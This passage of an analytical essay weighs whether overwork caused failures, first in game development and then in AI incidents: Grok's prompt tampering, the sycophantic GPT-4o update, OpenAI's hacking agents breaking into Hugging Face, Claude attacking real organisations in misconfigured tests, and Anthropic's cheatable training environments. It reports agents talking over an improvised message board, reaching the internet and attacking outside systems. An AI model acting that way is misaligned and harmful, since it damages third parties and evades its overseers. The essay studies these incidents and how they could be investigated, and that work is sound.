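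This pattern fits the sleep research, in which impairment builds up over many nights of short sleep. But six cases are few, and the short crunches may have worked because the teams were well organised. Two of the studios that used short crunches also met often to re-estimate their tasks and kept the schedule up to date. The studios that crunched throughout often had an unreasonable schedule from the start.

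A later study of post-mortems found, by contrast, that crunch was slightly more common among higher-rated games. *What Makes a Game High-rated?* (Ullmann, Politowski and colleagues, 2022) compared 48 games that scored above 85 with 152 that scored lower, and no factor it examined had a strong relationship with the scores. The higher-rated games also had larger teams, with a median of 20 people instead of 11, and fewer problems with delays, budgets and project size. Crunch might therefore have accompanied ambitious projects in this sample and troubled ones in the Game Outcomes Project's.

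Neither study can establish how often crunch happens or what effects it has. Edholm and colleagues note that a studio may not mention crunch if it regards it as a normal part of making games. Studios are also unlikely to write about games they are ashamed of. Critics' scores measure how good a game is, which depends only partly on bugs.

### Whether trouble causes the crunch

If projects crunch because they are already in trouble, crunch will look harmful even when it makes no difference. In an invented example, 40 of 100 projects are in trouble, and 32 of these crunch, as do 12 of the 60 sound ones. Half of the troubled projects and a tenth of the sound ones have a bad launch, whether or not they crunch. About 39% of the projects that crunched will then have a bad launch, compared with 16% of the rest.

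Crunch can prevent some bad launches and still be associated with a higher rate of them. If it lowered the chance of a bad launch in a troubled project from 50% to 40%, about 32% of the projects that crunched would have a bad launch, still twice the rate of those that didn't.

Tozour and colleagues knew of this objection and tried to test it. They built a statistical model that predicted each game's score from the survey answers, leaving out the five about overtime. If crunch rescues troubled projects, they reasoned, the games with the most crunch should have scored higher than the model predicted. Those games scored very slightly lower, with correlations of −0.07 and −0.10 that could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers concluded that crunch does not help a troubled project and probably makes it worse.

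The result does not support the second half of that conclusion. The harm from crunch also nearly vanished once the model controlled for the other answers, as one would expect if trouble explained most of the original link.

The test was also unlikely to find an effect in either direction. The model included answers about poor planning and staff turnover, and turnover had a correlation of 0.51 with crunch. Staff may leave because of crunch, in which case the model attributed part of the harm from crunch to turnover. More generally, if the other answers had predicted the amount of crunch perfectly, the model would have shown no separate effect of crunch, whatever its real effect. A model with more than 100 questions and only 273 responses also fits a lot of noise. When the researchers tested a similar model on responses that had not been used to fit it, the correlation between its predictions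 and the real scores fell from 0.82 to 0.51.

### Good games made under crunch, and bad ones made without a plan

Two of the most acclaimed games of the past decade were made under heavy crunch. Dan Houser, a co-founder of Rockstar Games, spoke in 2018 of 100-hour weeks on Red Dead Redemption 2. He later said he meant four senior writers over three weeks, but other employees described long periods of overtime to the gaming website Kotaku. The game averages 97 on Metacritic. The Last of Us Part II, from the studio Naughty Dog, averages 93. Kotaku reported in 2020 that the game's developers had worked many late nights and weekends.

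These games show that crunch doesn't always ruin a game, but they aren't evidence that crunch made them good, because both studios also had money, experienced staff and permission to release late. Rockstar delayed Red Dead Redemption 2 more than once, and Bloomberg notes that thousands of people work on games of its kind.

Other games had bad launches mainly because of what their studios had planned or promised, rather than because developers were tired. Ullmann and colleagues recall that No Man's Sky, a space game from the small studio Hello Games, drew strong criticism and refund requests because it lacked promised features. BioWare's Anthem came out in 2019 with many bugs and mediocre reviews. Kotaku found that the studio had spent nearly seven years on it but began full production only in the last 18 months, because its leaders kept changing their minds.

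Anthem's developers also described exhausting hours, but large games made without crunch are hard to find, whether they failed or succeeded, so it is hard to tell from such examples whether crunch caused a failure. *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* describes studios that avoided crunch by adding up to 15% to 25% of spare time to their schedules, and whose leaders said they delivered good games on time. However, a studio whose publisher grants it that much time may also be better run in other ways, which could explain its results.

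### Data that would separate the explanations

In the best test, a studio would record how far behind schedule each team was before anyone worked overtime, then randomly choose which of the delayed teams worked overtime and which got a later deadline or a smaller task. Months later, it would compare the bugs in their work. Studios may be unwilling to do this with a whole game, but they could try it with small teams for three or four weeks.

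A studio could learn a lot without an experiment by using records it already has. Bug trackers and code repositories can often show when a fault entered the code and when somebody found it. Comparing the same programmer's work in 40-hour and 70-hour weeks would remove differences between people and between studios. The studio would also need to count new bugs separately from fixed ones, because a final crunch is mostly fixing. A team that fixes 500 bugs and introduces 200 has improved the game, even if it introduced twice as many per hour as it would have when rested.

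Byron, a member of the Game Outcomes Project, proposed that teams track how much work they finish, how many hours it takes and how much of that time they spend fixing bugs. In his example, five people work 40 hours each and finish 20 units of work, or 10 hours per unit. They spend 10% of their time on bugs, so he subtracts 10% and gets a rating of 9. The formula is flawed because a team that spends more time on bugs appears to need fewer hours per unit. The three records would be valuable if kept separate. Byron asked studios to share their records.

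Deadlines that move for outside reasons would also help. If a console maker postponed its new machine by three months, the studios making games for it would get extra time whether or not they were in trouble. Researchers could then compare their games with those of studios whose deadlines stayed the same.

### What carries over to AI labs

The decision to release Cyberpunk 2077 is the part of its history most relevant to AI labs. Testers had already found many of the game's worst faults, so they did not need to be more alert to catch them. A lab can have the same problem if its evaluators report a danger when its executives have already announced a release date, and shorter hours for the evaluators would do little to solve it.

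The failures of the other checks also have close parallels in AI. CD Projekt's developers mostly played a version of the game that ran better than the one many customers bought. A lab makes a similar mistake if it evaluates an early version of a model and releases a later one without repeating the tests. Console reviewers had one day with the game, and some outside testers of AI models have had only a few days. A certifier that passes a game or a model because its maker promises to fix it later is no longer an independent check.

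Video games are a weaker comparison when it comes to fixing a flawed release. A studio can patch a broken game, and in the meantime most players suffer nothing worse than lost playing time and a wait for a refund. A lab can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and a patch doesn't undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model's help.

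Players also found Cyberpunk 2077's faults on the first day because they appeared on screen, and CD Projekt suffered the consequences almost immediately. Some faults in AI models are just as visible, but ordinary users are unlikely to notice that a model falsifies data in one run out of 600 or could help an expert build a weapon.

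## Whether overwork can be shown to have caused AI incidents

Since 2025, several AI incidents have involved a check that somebody missed, skipped or overruled, often at companies where staff report very long hours. The published accounts are detailed enough to partly test whether crunch caused these incidents, but they omit much of the information needed for a full test.

### What would count as evidence

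A convincing case that crunch contributed to an incident would need four things:

- **A failed human check.** Someone missed a fault, skipped a step or ignored a warning.
- **Records of hours or load.** These should cover the people involved. Reports that a company works late are weaker, because the person who made the mistake may have just come back from holiday.
- **A deadline in force.** People can be exhausted without one, but a deadline would help explain why they kept working or cut a step.
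- **A reason to think that a rested or less loaded team would have acted differently.**

The last is the hardest to establish, even with perfect records. In the 2004 hospital trial, interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. If long shifts never prevented an error, the schedule accounted for 36 of the 136, or 26%, and nobody could tell which 36. In general, the chance that overwork explains a particular error is

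1 − (error rate when rested ÷ error rate when overworked).

Overwork is more likely than not to explain an error only if it at least doubles the error rate. An investigator who knew only that an intern had worked 85 hours that week should therefore still conclude that overwork probably wasn't the cause. The details of the error can change those odds. Falling asleep at a screen is much stronger evidence of fatigue than choosing the wrong policy.

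### Three Grok failures in 2025

One xAI employee made the February 2025 prompt change about Musk and Trump without approval. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI had released Grok 3 the week before, after building it in record time. That same week, co-founder Babuschkin also had to deal with Grok telling users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty.

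The engineers were probably busy, but xAI attributed the change to the employee's unfamiliarity with its culture, and a well-rested newcomer could have done the same thing. Babuschkin also said that the system was "working as it should", because users could read the prompt and xAI reversed the change once they complained. If he meant it, xAI left open the gap that allowed the change because he did not see it as a problem, and giving engineers more free time would not have led them to close it.

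The next unauthorised change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The person who made the change may have been tired, since 3:15 a.m. is close to the low point of the body clock, but xAI did not disclose where they were or when they had woken up, and in western Europe it was around midday. The change also looks deliberate. Someone got round the review process and gave Grok a specific political instruction, and none of the research on sleep loss suggests that tired people are prone to doing that.

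On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI said that outdated code had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

This failure fits the crunch explanation best of the three. A hurried reviewer could miss outdated code slipping back into a live system. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that its staff regularly worked nights and weekends at the time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May, yet the update stayed live for most of a day. However, xAI did not disclose who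 had reviewed the update or whether they were also working on Grok 4, and someone had originally written the instruction about political correctness on purpose.

### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter a photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

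Siddiqui and colleagues traced the images to choices xAI made over many months. Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok. The company had once told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had dropped that rule by summer 2025. One worker estimated that Grok was already complying with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

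The evidence of long hours is as good for this incident as for the antisemitic posts, because it comes from the same investigation. But long hours explain very little of what happened, since the safety teams had noticed the danger and managers had months to act on it. A heavy workload may have contributed slightly, as staff at X had trouble working out which xAI team to contact, but even that sounds more like poor organisation than fatigue.

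### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update as a deliberate decision. The company considered holding the update back because its testers were uneasy about it, and now says that launching it was the wrong call. Nothing in its account suggests that the people who decided were too rushed to think.

There is no sign of an outside deadline either. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Staff may still have had an internal deadline.

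Workload is a more plausible explanation for the missing sycophancy test. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but it had not yet made that work part of its release checks. A staff shortage could explain the delay, but so could low priority. OpenAI gives roughly the second explanation, saying that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was less formal than its process for recognised safety risks.

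Working outside normal hours limited the damage, because the problem would have lasted longer if staff had waited until Monday to respond. The rollout finished on a Friday, staff monitored it over the weekend, and late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the old version on Monday. But OpenAI could also have released the update on a Monday and done the same monitoring in office hours.

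### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff had at least three earlier chances to see how serious the problem was.

The first came in late May, when an internal team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and repaired it over two days, and the hacking evaluations resumed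 on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved. By then it was a week since the break-in had ended, 23 days since the on-call decision and about eight weeks since the first team had noticed something wrong.

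OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It doesn't report how many people were on call on 27 June, how long they had been on duty or how many other alerts they had to handle. It describes the testing as routine and mentions no deadline. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, when the staff on call may have had fewer colleagues to consult, which is a reason to ask about staffing but not evidence that anyone was tired.

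OpenAI's responders in early July made an error that resembles the effects of fatigue. Like the Texas City operators, who treated a symptom without asking about its cause, they repaired the damaged service without recognising how the agents were working together. But rested people also make this kind of error, especially if another team holds the missing information. The responders of 27 June correctly identified where the activity came from but misjudged how dangerous it was, perhaps because they expected hacking during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. On the published evidence, unclear rules seem a better explanation than tiredness, though that evidence comes from OpenAI, which did not report on tiredness.

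OpenAI's new rules would help in either case. Its monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a much safer default for someone who has just woken up than the one on 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI is also working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

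The same rules could also wear people out. Twenty severe alerts in a night, at half an hour each, would take one person ten hours, and a responder who has dismissed 19 false alarms may not check the twentieth alert carefully. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it expects.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking evaluations for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built them, had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

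Anthropic lists the checks that could have caught the problem: confirming before each test that internet access was off, monitoring the runs live, and reading the transcripts or network logs more carefully. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to check on it while it was in progress.

Lack of time does not obviously explain these gaps. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and had found the first three cases by the next day. The search produced results within two days, so Anthropic probably hadn't done it earlier because nobody had thought of it, although the company may have put far more people on it in July than it could normally spare.

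Haste did affect the investigation. Anthropic said in September that it had used a quick AI-assisted search so that it could disclose the incidents promptly, and that the search missed the transcripts containing the fourth case. For the same reason, it had claimed too confidently in July that Claude believed it was in a simulation. A fuller analysis suggested that Claude had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. This is a rare case of an AI lab admitting that time pressure made its safety work worse. Disclosing quickly was defensible because the organisations Claude had attacked needed to know, and Anthropic corrected both mistakes within six weeks.

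### Overloaded reviewers at Anthropic

The best published evidence of overload at any lab concerns training environments, which are tasks that reward models for succeeding. If a task is broken or easy to cheat on, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic uses automated tools to flag suspicious environments, and a person then has to judge each flag.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this system was "under strain" by spring 2026 because the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Faults arose faster than staff could fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

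Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the hacking incidents. That claim is a chain with four links:

1. The vetting system had more environments than it could handle.
2. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training.
3. Training on flawed environments can make a model reckless.
4. It did so in the models that attacked real organisations.

Anthropic documents the overload and the flawed environments but doesn't establish that reviewers dismissed warnings because they were overloaded. Their tools may instead have raised so many false alarms that dismissing one seemed reasonable. To test the third link, researchers trained a model on 80 environments known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's public models did. However, a model trained only on faulty tasks is an extreme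 case.

The fourth link is the weakest. Anthropic looked for the origin of Claude's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of this reasoning in the training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that Claude was not learning it directly from the training environments.

Even so, this is the only account here in which a lab describes a safety check as overloaded. Anthropic could publish data it already has on how many flags each reviewer handled per week before and after the freeze, and what share of them the reviewer wrongly dismissed. If that share fell when the workload did, this would be the first direct measurement of reviewer overload weakening a safety check at an AI lab. But Anthropic rebuilt the process at the same time as the workload changed, so the new process would have to be ruled out as the cause.

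### The cases compared

| Case | Human check that failed | Hours or load of the people involved | Deadline | Would rest or a lighter load have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Nobody else approved the change | Not reported | None reported; Grok 3 had just launched | Doubtful |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed review | Not reported; change made at about 3:15 a.m. | None reported | Unlikely |
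| Grok, July 2025 | Nobody caught the outdated code before release | Not reported; nights and weekends common at xAI | Grok 4 launched the next day | Plausible |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Managers ignored warnings | Not reported; nights and weekends common at xAI | None reported | Unlikely |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI overruled testers and had no sycophancy test | Not reported | None reported | Perhaps for the test, doubtful for the decision |
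| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Early warnings did not stop the tests | Not reported; alerts fell at weekends | None reported | Possible |
| Anthropic's tests, found July–August 2026 | Nobody confirmed that the internet was off | Not reported | None reported | Possible |
| Anthropic's training environments, spring 2026 | Reviewers dismissed correct warnings | "Under strain", no figures | None reported | Likely, but the link to the incidents is only suspected |

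A human check failed or was missing in every case, but this does little to show that overwork was the cause. Incidents become public only after they get past the checks, so the same pattern would appear at a lab where people worked normal hours. To learn whether crunch makes such failures more common, researchers would also need data on the launches and tests that went well, including the hours people worked on them.

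None of the published accounts gives the working hours or recent sleep of anyone whose decision mattered, so fatigue can be neither shown nor ruled out in most of these cases. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the May prompt change or the sexualised images, because both look deliberate. Anthropic's account provides somewhat better support for overload than there is for fatigue. Staff hours would be most worth examining in the July 2025 Grok failure.

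### What accident investigators ask

Investigators of air, rail and shipping accidents routinely collect the information that is missing for AI incidents. They typically establish when the person involved slept, woke and was on duty in the 72 hours before the accident, and what they did in between. They check what people remember against rosters and phone records. Then they ask whether fatigue tends to produce that kind of mistake.

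The Texas City investigators had such records for the board operator and still called fatigue only a likely contributor. Without the records, they could have said almost nothing about whether fatigue contributed.

The equivalent questions about the on-call decision of 27 June would fit on one page. How many hours had the responders slept on each of the previous three nights? How long had they been on call, and how often had alerts woken them? How many other alerts were open? Whom could they ask for a second opinion? Did anyone need the evaluation results by a certain date? A company could publish a summary of the answers without naming anyone.

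Outside reviewers have not filled the gap so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That left out the observation in May and the decision of 27 June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR has proposed for future investigations. They concern the models' motives, training and safeguards, and none of those in the summary is about staff hours or workload. METR wants the right to interview employees, and Anthropic has agreed to let its staff share confidential information with METR's investigators, who could also ask about hours and workload.

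Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", meaning a review that looks for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to punish. Reviewers can still ask people about sleep under this approach, and people are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect to lose their jobs. But a team that avoids discussing individuals could easily leave the question out.

Legal duties to report incidents may not cover these cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking.

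California's lawsuit might produce more evidence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs before the attack, putting growth ahead of safety and withholding details from investigators. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. The accusations are not evidence of overwork, and a company defending itself against them has little reason to volunteer that its staff were overstretched. But if the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the state could request the on-call roster for 27 June.

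## Who leaves, who stays and what that does to safety teams

Rest or a later deadline can undo some of the harm from a crunch, but neither brings back people who have left. Over months and years, a hardcore culture can deter some people from applying, lead others to leave, and make some who stay stop objecting. Each effect could remove or silence the people most likely to say that a launch should wait. Most of the evidence from AI labs concerns xAI. It shows that the company lost safety staff, but it does not show that long hours drove them out.

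### Who applies

A lab that expects 80 hours a week excludes people who can't work them, whatever their ability. A parent who has to collect a child at six can't follow a 996 schedule, and neither can someone who looks after an ill relative in the evenings. Health limits have the same effect. For example, a missed night's sleep can trigger seizures in people with epilepsy, so working through the night before a launch would be a medical risk for them. A job listing that asks for 70 hours a week, like the start-up Rilla's, leads all these people to rule themselves out, so the lab doesn't need to reject them.

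Youngjoo Cha, a sociologist at Indiana University, found a similar effect among people who already had the job. In her 2013 study of American workers, mothers were more likely to leave male-dominated occupations when they worked 50 hours a week or more. She did not find this effect for men or for women without children.

How much long hours hurt a lab's hiring depends on how many good candidates it has. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution and that the hours rule out half of the candidates regardless of ability. If the lab would have hired the best five of 100, it now hires the best five of 50, and its recruits are about 0.3 standard deviations weaker on average, which it might never notice. But if only ten qualified people would have applied, it has to take all five who remain, and they are about 0.7 standard deviations weaker on average than the best five of the ten. People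 who can test models for dangerous capabilities are scarce, so a safety team probably loses more than a general engineering team does.

### Who leaves

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that these same people would have complained most effectively. An evaluator at an AI lab who keeps asking for more time and being refused has little reason to give up weekends for the next launch, especially since rival labs are hiring.

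Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people in a team of 20 would speak up against a premature launch. Each year half of these objectors leave, compared with 15% of the others, and only one recruit in ten is an objector. The team has about three objectors after one year and two after two years. The share of staff who leave falls from 24% in the first year to 20% in the second, because fewer of the people most inclined to leave remain. A manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in morale.

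Someone who is worried about a lab's safety may put up with terrible hours because they expect a less careful person to replace them if they leave. Labs don't publish the figures that would show whether people with this worry more often stay or leave.

In November 2022, Twitter's staff had to choose openly whether to stay. Musk had already laid off about half of them when he sent the rest his "extremely hardcore" email. Anyone who did not click "yes" by the next day's deadline would leave with three months' pay. News reports at the time estimated that more than 1,000 people left.

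The ultimatum shows that many people will refuse such terms when they have to decide at once and the company pays them to leave. It can't show how many left because of the hours, since staff were also reacting to a new owner and to the layoffs. It also doesn't show whether the more safety-minded people were more likely to leave. X, as the company is now called, later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut the number of engineers working on trust and safety by 80%, but that figure combines resignations with layoffs.

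### Who stays but stops objecting

Some people stay because they would lose too much by leaving. A Twitter employee on an H-1B work visa who refused Musk's terms generally had 60 days to find another employer or leave the United States. An AI researcher may be waiting for shares worth millions of dollars. Either could disagree with the company's decisions and still conclude that it is unwise to argue.

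This kind of silence is common well beyond AI. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. A former xAI employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) described the same effect: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." That is one anonymous person's view.

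Silence and departures make each other worse. If five people notice a problem and each has a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If each has only a 10% chance, it falls to 41%, and if three of the five have also left, it falls to 19%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is optimistic, because seeing one colleague punished can silence everyone else at once.

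When nobody objects at a launch meeting, an executive can't tell whether the people there are satisfied or have given up objecting.

### The cost of replacing people

Attrition also reduces the amount of work a team can do. If a team of *N* people loses a share *a* of them each year, and each replacement takes *r* years to become useful, the annual loss is

*N* × *a* × *r* person-years.

If replacements take six months to become useful, a team of 20 loses 20 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.5 person-years of work a year at 15% attrition, and 5 at 50%. This is the loss if the lab fills each post immediately and nobody spends time training the newcomer. The table adds the time lost to vacancies and training, assuming each post stays empty for three months and a colleague then gives the newcomer one day a week for six months.

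| | 15% attrition | 50% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave in a year | 3 | 10 |
| Lost while replacements learn | 1.5 person-years | 5 person-years |
| Lost while posts are empty | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Colleagues' time for training | 0.3 | 1 |
| Total lost | 2.55 | 8.5 |
| Weekly hours needed to do the work of 20 people on 40 hours | 46 | 70 |

The last row shows how attrition could cause crunch as well as result from it. With 50% attrition, the team has the useful capacity of 11.5 people. To do the work of 20, its members would have to work about 70 hours a week, even if they got as much done per hour as before. Those hours might lead some of them to leave too.

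The model's estimate of the loss is too high if newcomers can do part of the job from the first week. If their usefulness rises steadily from zero to normal over the six months, the loss while they learn is halved. The estimate is too low when the person leaving is the only one who knows why a test has a particular pass mark, or which strange scores usually come from a broken test. The model also leaves out growth. A team that doubles from 10 to 20 people has ten newcomers to train even if nobody leaves, and OpenAI's staff tripled during the year that the engineer French-Owen spent there.

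### Departures and defects

Departures may also affect software quality. In 2010, Audris Mockus studied a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. According to Never Work in Theory's summary, *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), parts of the software were more likely to have customer-reported defects if people had recently left the organisation. An influx of newcomers did not seem to increase defects, perhaps because they were given simple tasks at first.

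This contrast suggests that turnover damages labs mainly because they lose what the leavers knew. It also implies that newcomers cause little trouble as long as someone experienced gives them easy work, which may not be possible in a team that has just lost its experienced members.

Mockus noted, however, that organisational upheaval was not the main driver of quality. The setting was also unusual. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) point out in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and that layoffs were common. People who fear for their jobs may do worse work before anyone leaves, so the same turmoil could have caused both the departures and some of the defects.

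In the other study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tried to predict which binaries, or compiled files, in Windows Vista were prone to failure. They used eight measures of the organisation behind each file. One was the number of engineers who had worked on the file and had since left Microsoft. Others included the total number who had worked on it and how widely the work was spread across the organisation.

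About 86% of the files that the organisational measures flagged were failure-prone, and the measures identified 84% of all failure-prone files. For code churn, which is how much the code had changed, the figures were 79% and 80%. Measures of code complexity and test coverage also did worse overall. When other researchers repeated the analysis on a different large program, the organisational measures again beat churn, but a count of the bugs found before release did better still.

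The Vista result is weaker evidence about attrition than it appears, because departures were only one of the eight measures. A file that many people from many teams have edited also tends to have more former engineers, because more people have worked on it. The study shows that the organisation behind a piece of code matters, but not how many failures Microsoft would have avoided by keeping its staff.

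Both studies counted faults in products, not faults that evaluators missed. A safety team probably also gets worse at its job when experienced people leave, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### xAI's safety staff

Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. One resignation from a team of two or three removes half or a third of its staff until a replacement is ready.

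Three of the few senior people who had the other main responsibilities for preventing harm announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Norman Mu led safety work on the model's later training and reasoning, Vincent Stark was the head of product safety, and Alex Chen led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. In a farewell post, Mu mentioned that the team had produced xAI's first risk management framework and first model cards. Whoever took over would have had those documents but not the help of Mu, who had overseen them.

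Grok's flood of sexualised pictures began that same month. Despite the timing, the departures may not be to blame, because the company had already ignored its safety staff's warnings and might not have done better with more people giving them.

The founders left too. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported on 11 February 2026 that six of xAI's 12 founders, counting Musk among the 12, had gone. They included Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, and Igor Babuschkin, who had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm. Toby Pohlen, who had fondly described the 36-hour push to launch the first Grok, left later in February. He had spent only a few weeks in charge of Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job. xAI has reportedly paused the project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). By the end of March,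 DoNews' *xAI* listed every founder except Musk as gone.

One former employee told Field that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, because the company had let the safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. Another former employee said there was no safety work at all. This person said engineers put changes straight into the live product, and for a long time nobody reviewed them. A new organisation chart that Musk shared on X did not include a safety team.

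Other outlets repeated these claims, but their articles rely on the same two anonymous people. One of these articles, Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, reports complaints about carelessness and a failure to do anything new but none about hours, though its headline sounds like evidence of overwork.

The claim that xAI had no safety work left is probably too strong. Siddiqui and colleagues had reported earlier that month that xAI was trying to expand its AI safety team after the image scandal and had advertised new safety jobs. Both accounts could be partly right if the old team had left and the new one had barely started. In the capacity model, though, a lab that starts hiring after an incident has to wait months for the benefit.

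### "Everyone's job is safety"

MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that Musk replied to the former employees that everyone's job is safety, and that he cited Tesla and SpaceX as companies that manage without a safety team. The idea has some merit. If three people are officially responsible for safety, everyone else may assume it isn't their concern. A separate department with no power to stop a launch can also make a company look safer than it is.

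Making safety part of everyone's job doesn't give everyone the time or skill to do it. Under a deadline, an engineer who has to finish a feature and also test it for misuse is likely to drop the testing. Someone whose only job is to look for dangers can at least object to a launch without delaying their own work.

Musk offered SpaceX as a comparison, but its safety record is not entirely reassuring. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that in 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among SpaceX workers, and that some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. Workplace injuries are also a different problem from a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon.

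### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became a leader there, sued xAI and SpaceX in California in June 2026. He says he repeatedly complained about the neglect of safety in developing Grok. According to Claims Journal, the lawsuit alleges that Ba, his supervisor, refused to put safety mechanisms in place and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

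*xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 at which Kim repeated his account. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had answered that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX manager said at the hearing that she did not know about Kim's dismissal. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying.

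These are one side's allegations in an unresolved case, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded this, whereas one of Field's sources says that Musk himself was trying to make Grok more "unhinged".

If Kim is right, xAI lost one of its strongest advocates for caution because a manager dismissed him, and shorter hours would not have kept him. Colleagues who stayed and knew why he was dismissed would have had good reason to keep quiet.

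### Departures over health and pace

A few senior people at AI companies have linked their departures to their health. The clearest case is Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, who stepped down in July 2026. She told colleagues that she could no longer keep up with the pace of a start-up and had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. The Chinese news site ifeng included these remarks in its summary of a Business Insider report.

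Days later, The Information reported that Weng was going back to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She had said she wanted a more focused job than co-founder. Her case is good evidence that the pace can drive someone out of a particular role, but not that it drives people out of AI or even out of companies known for long hours.

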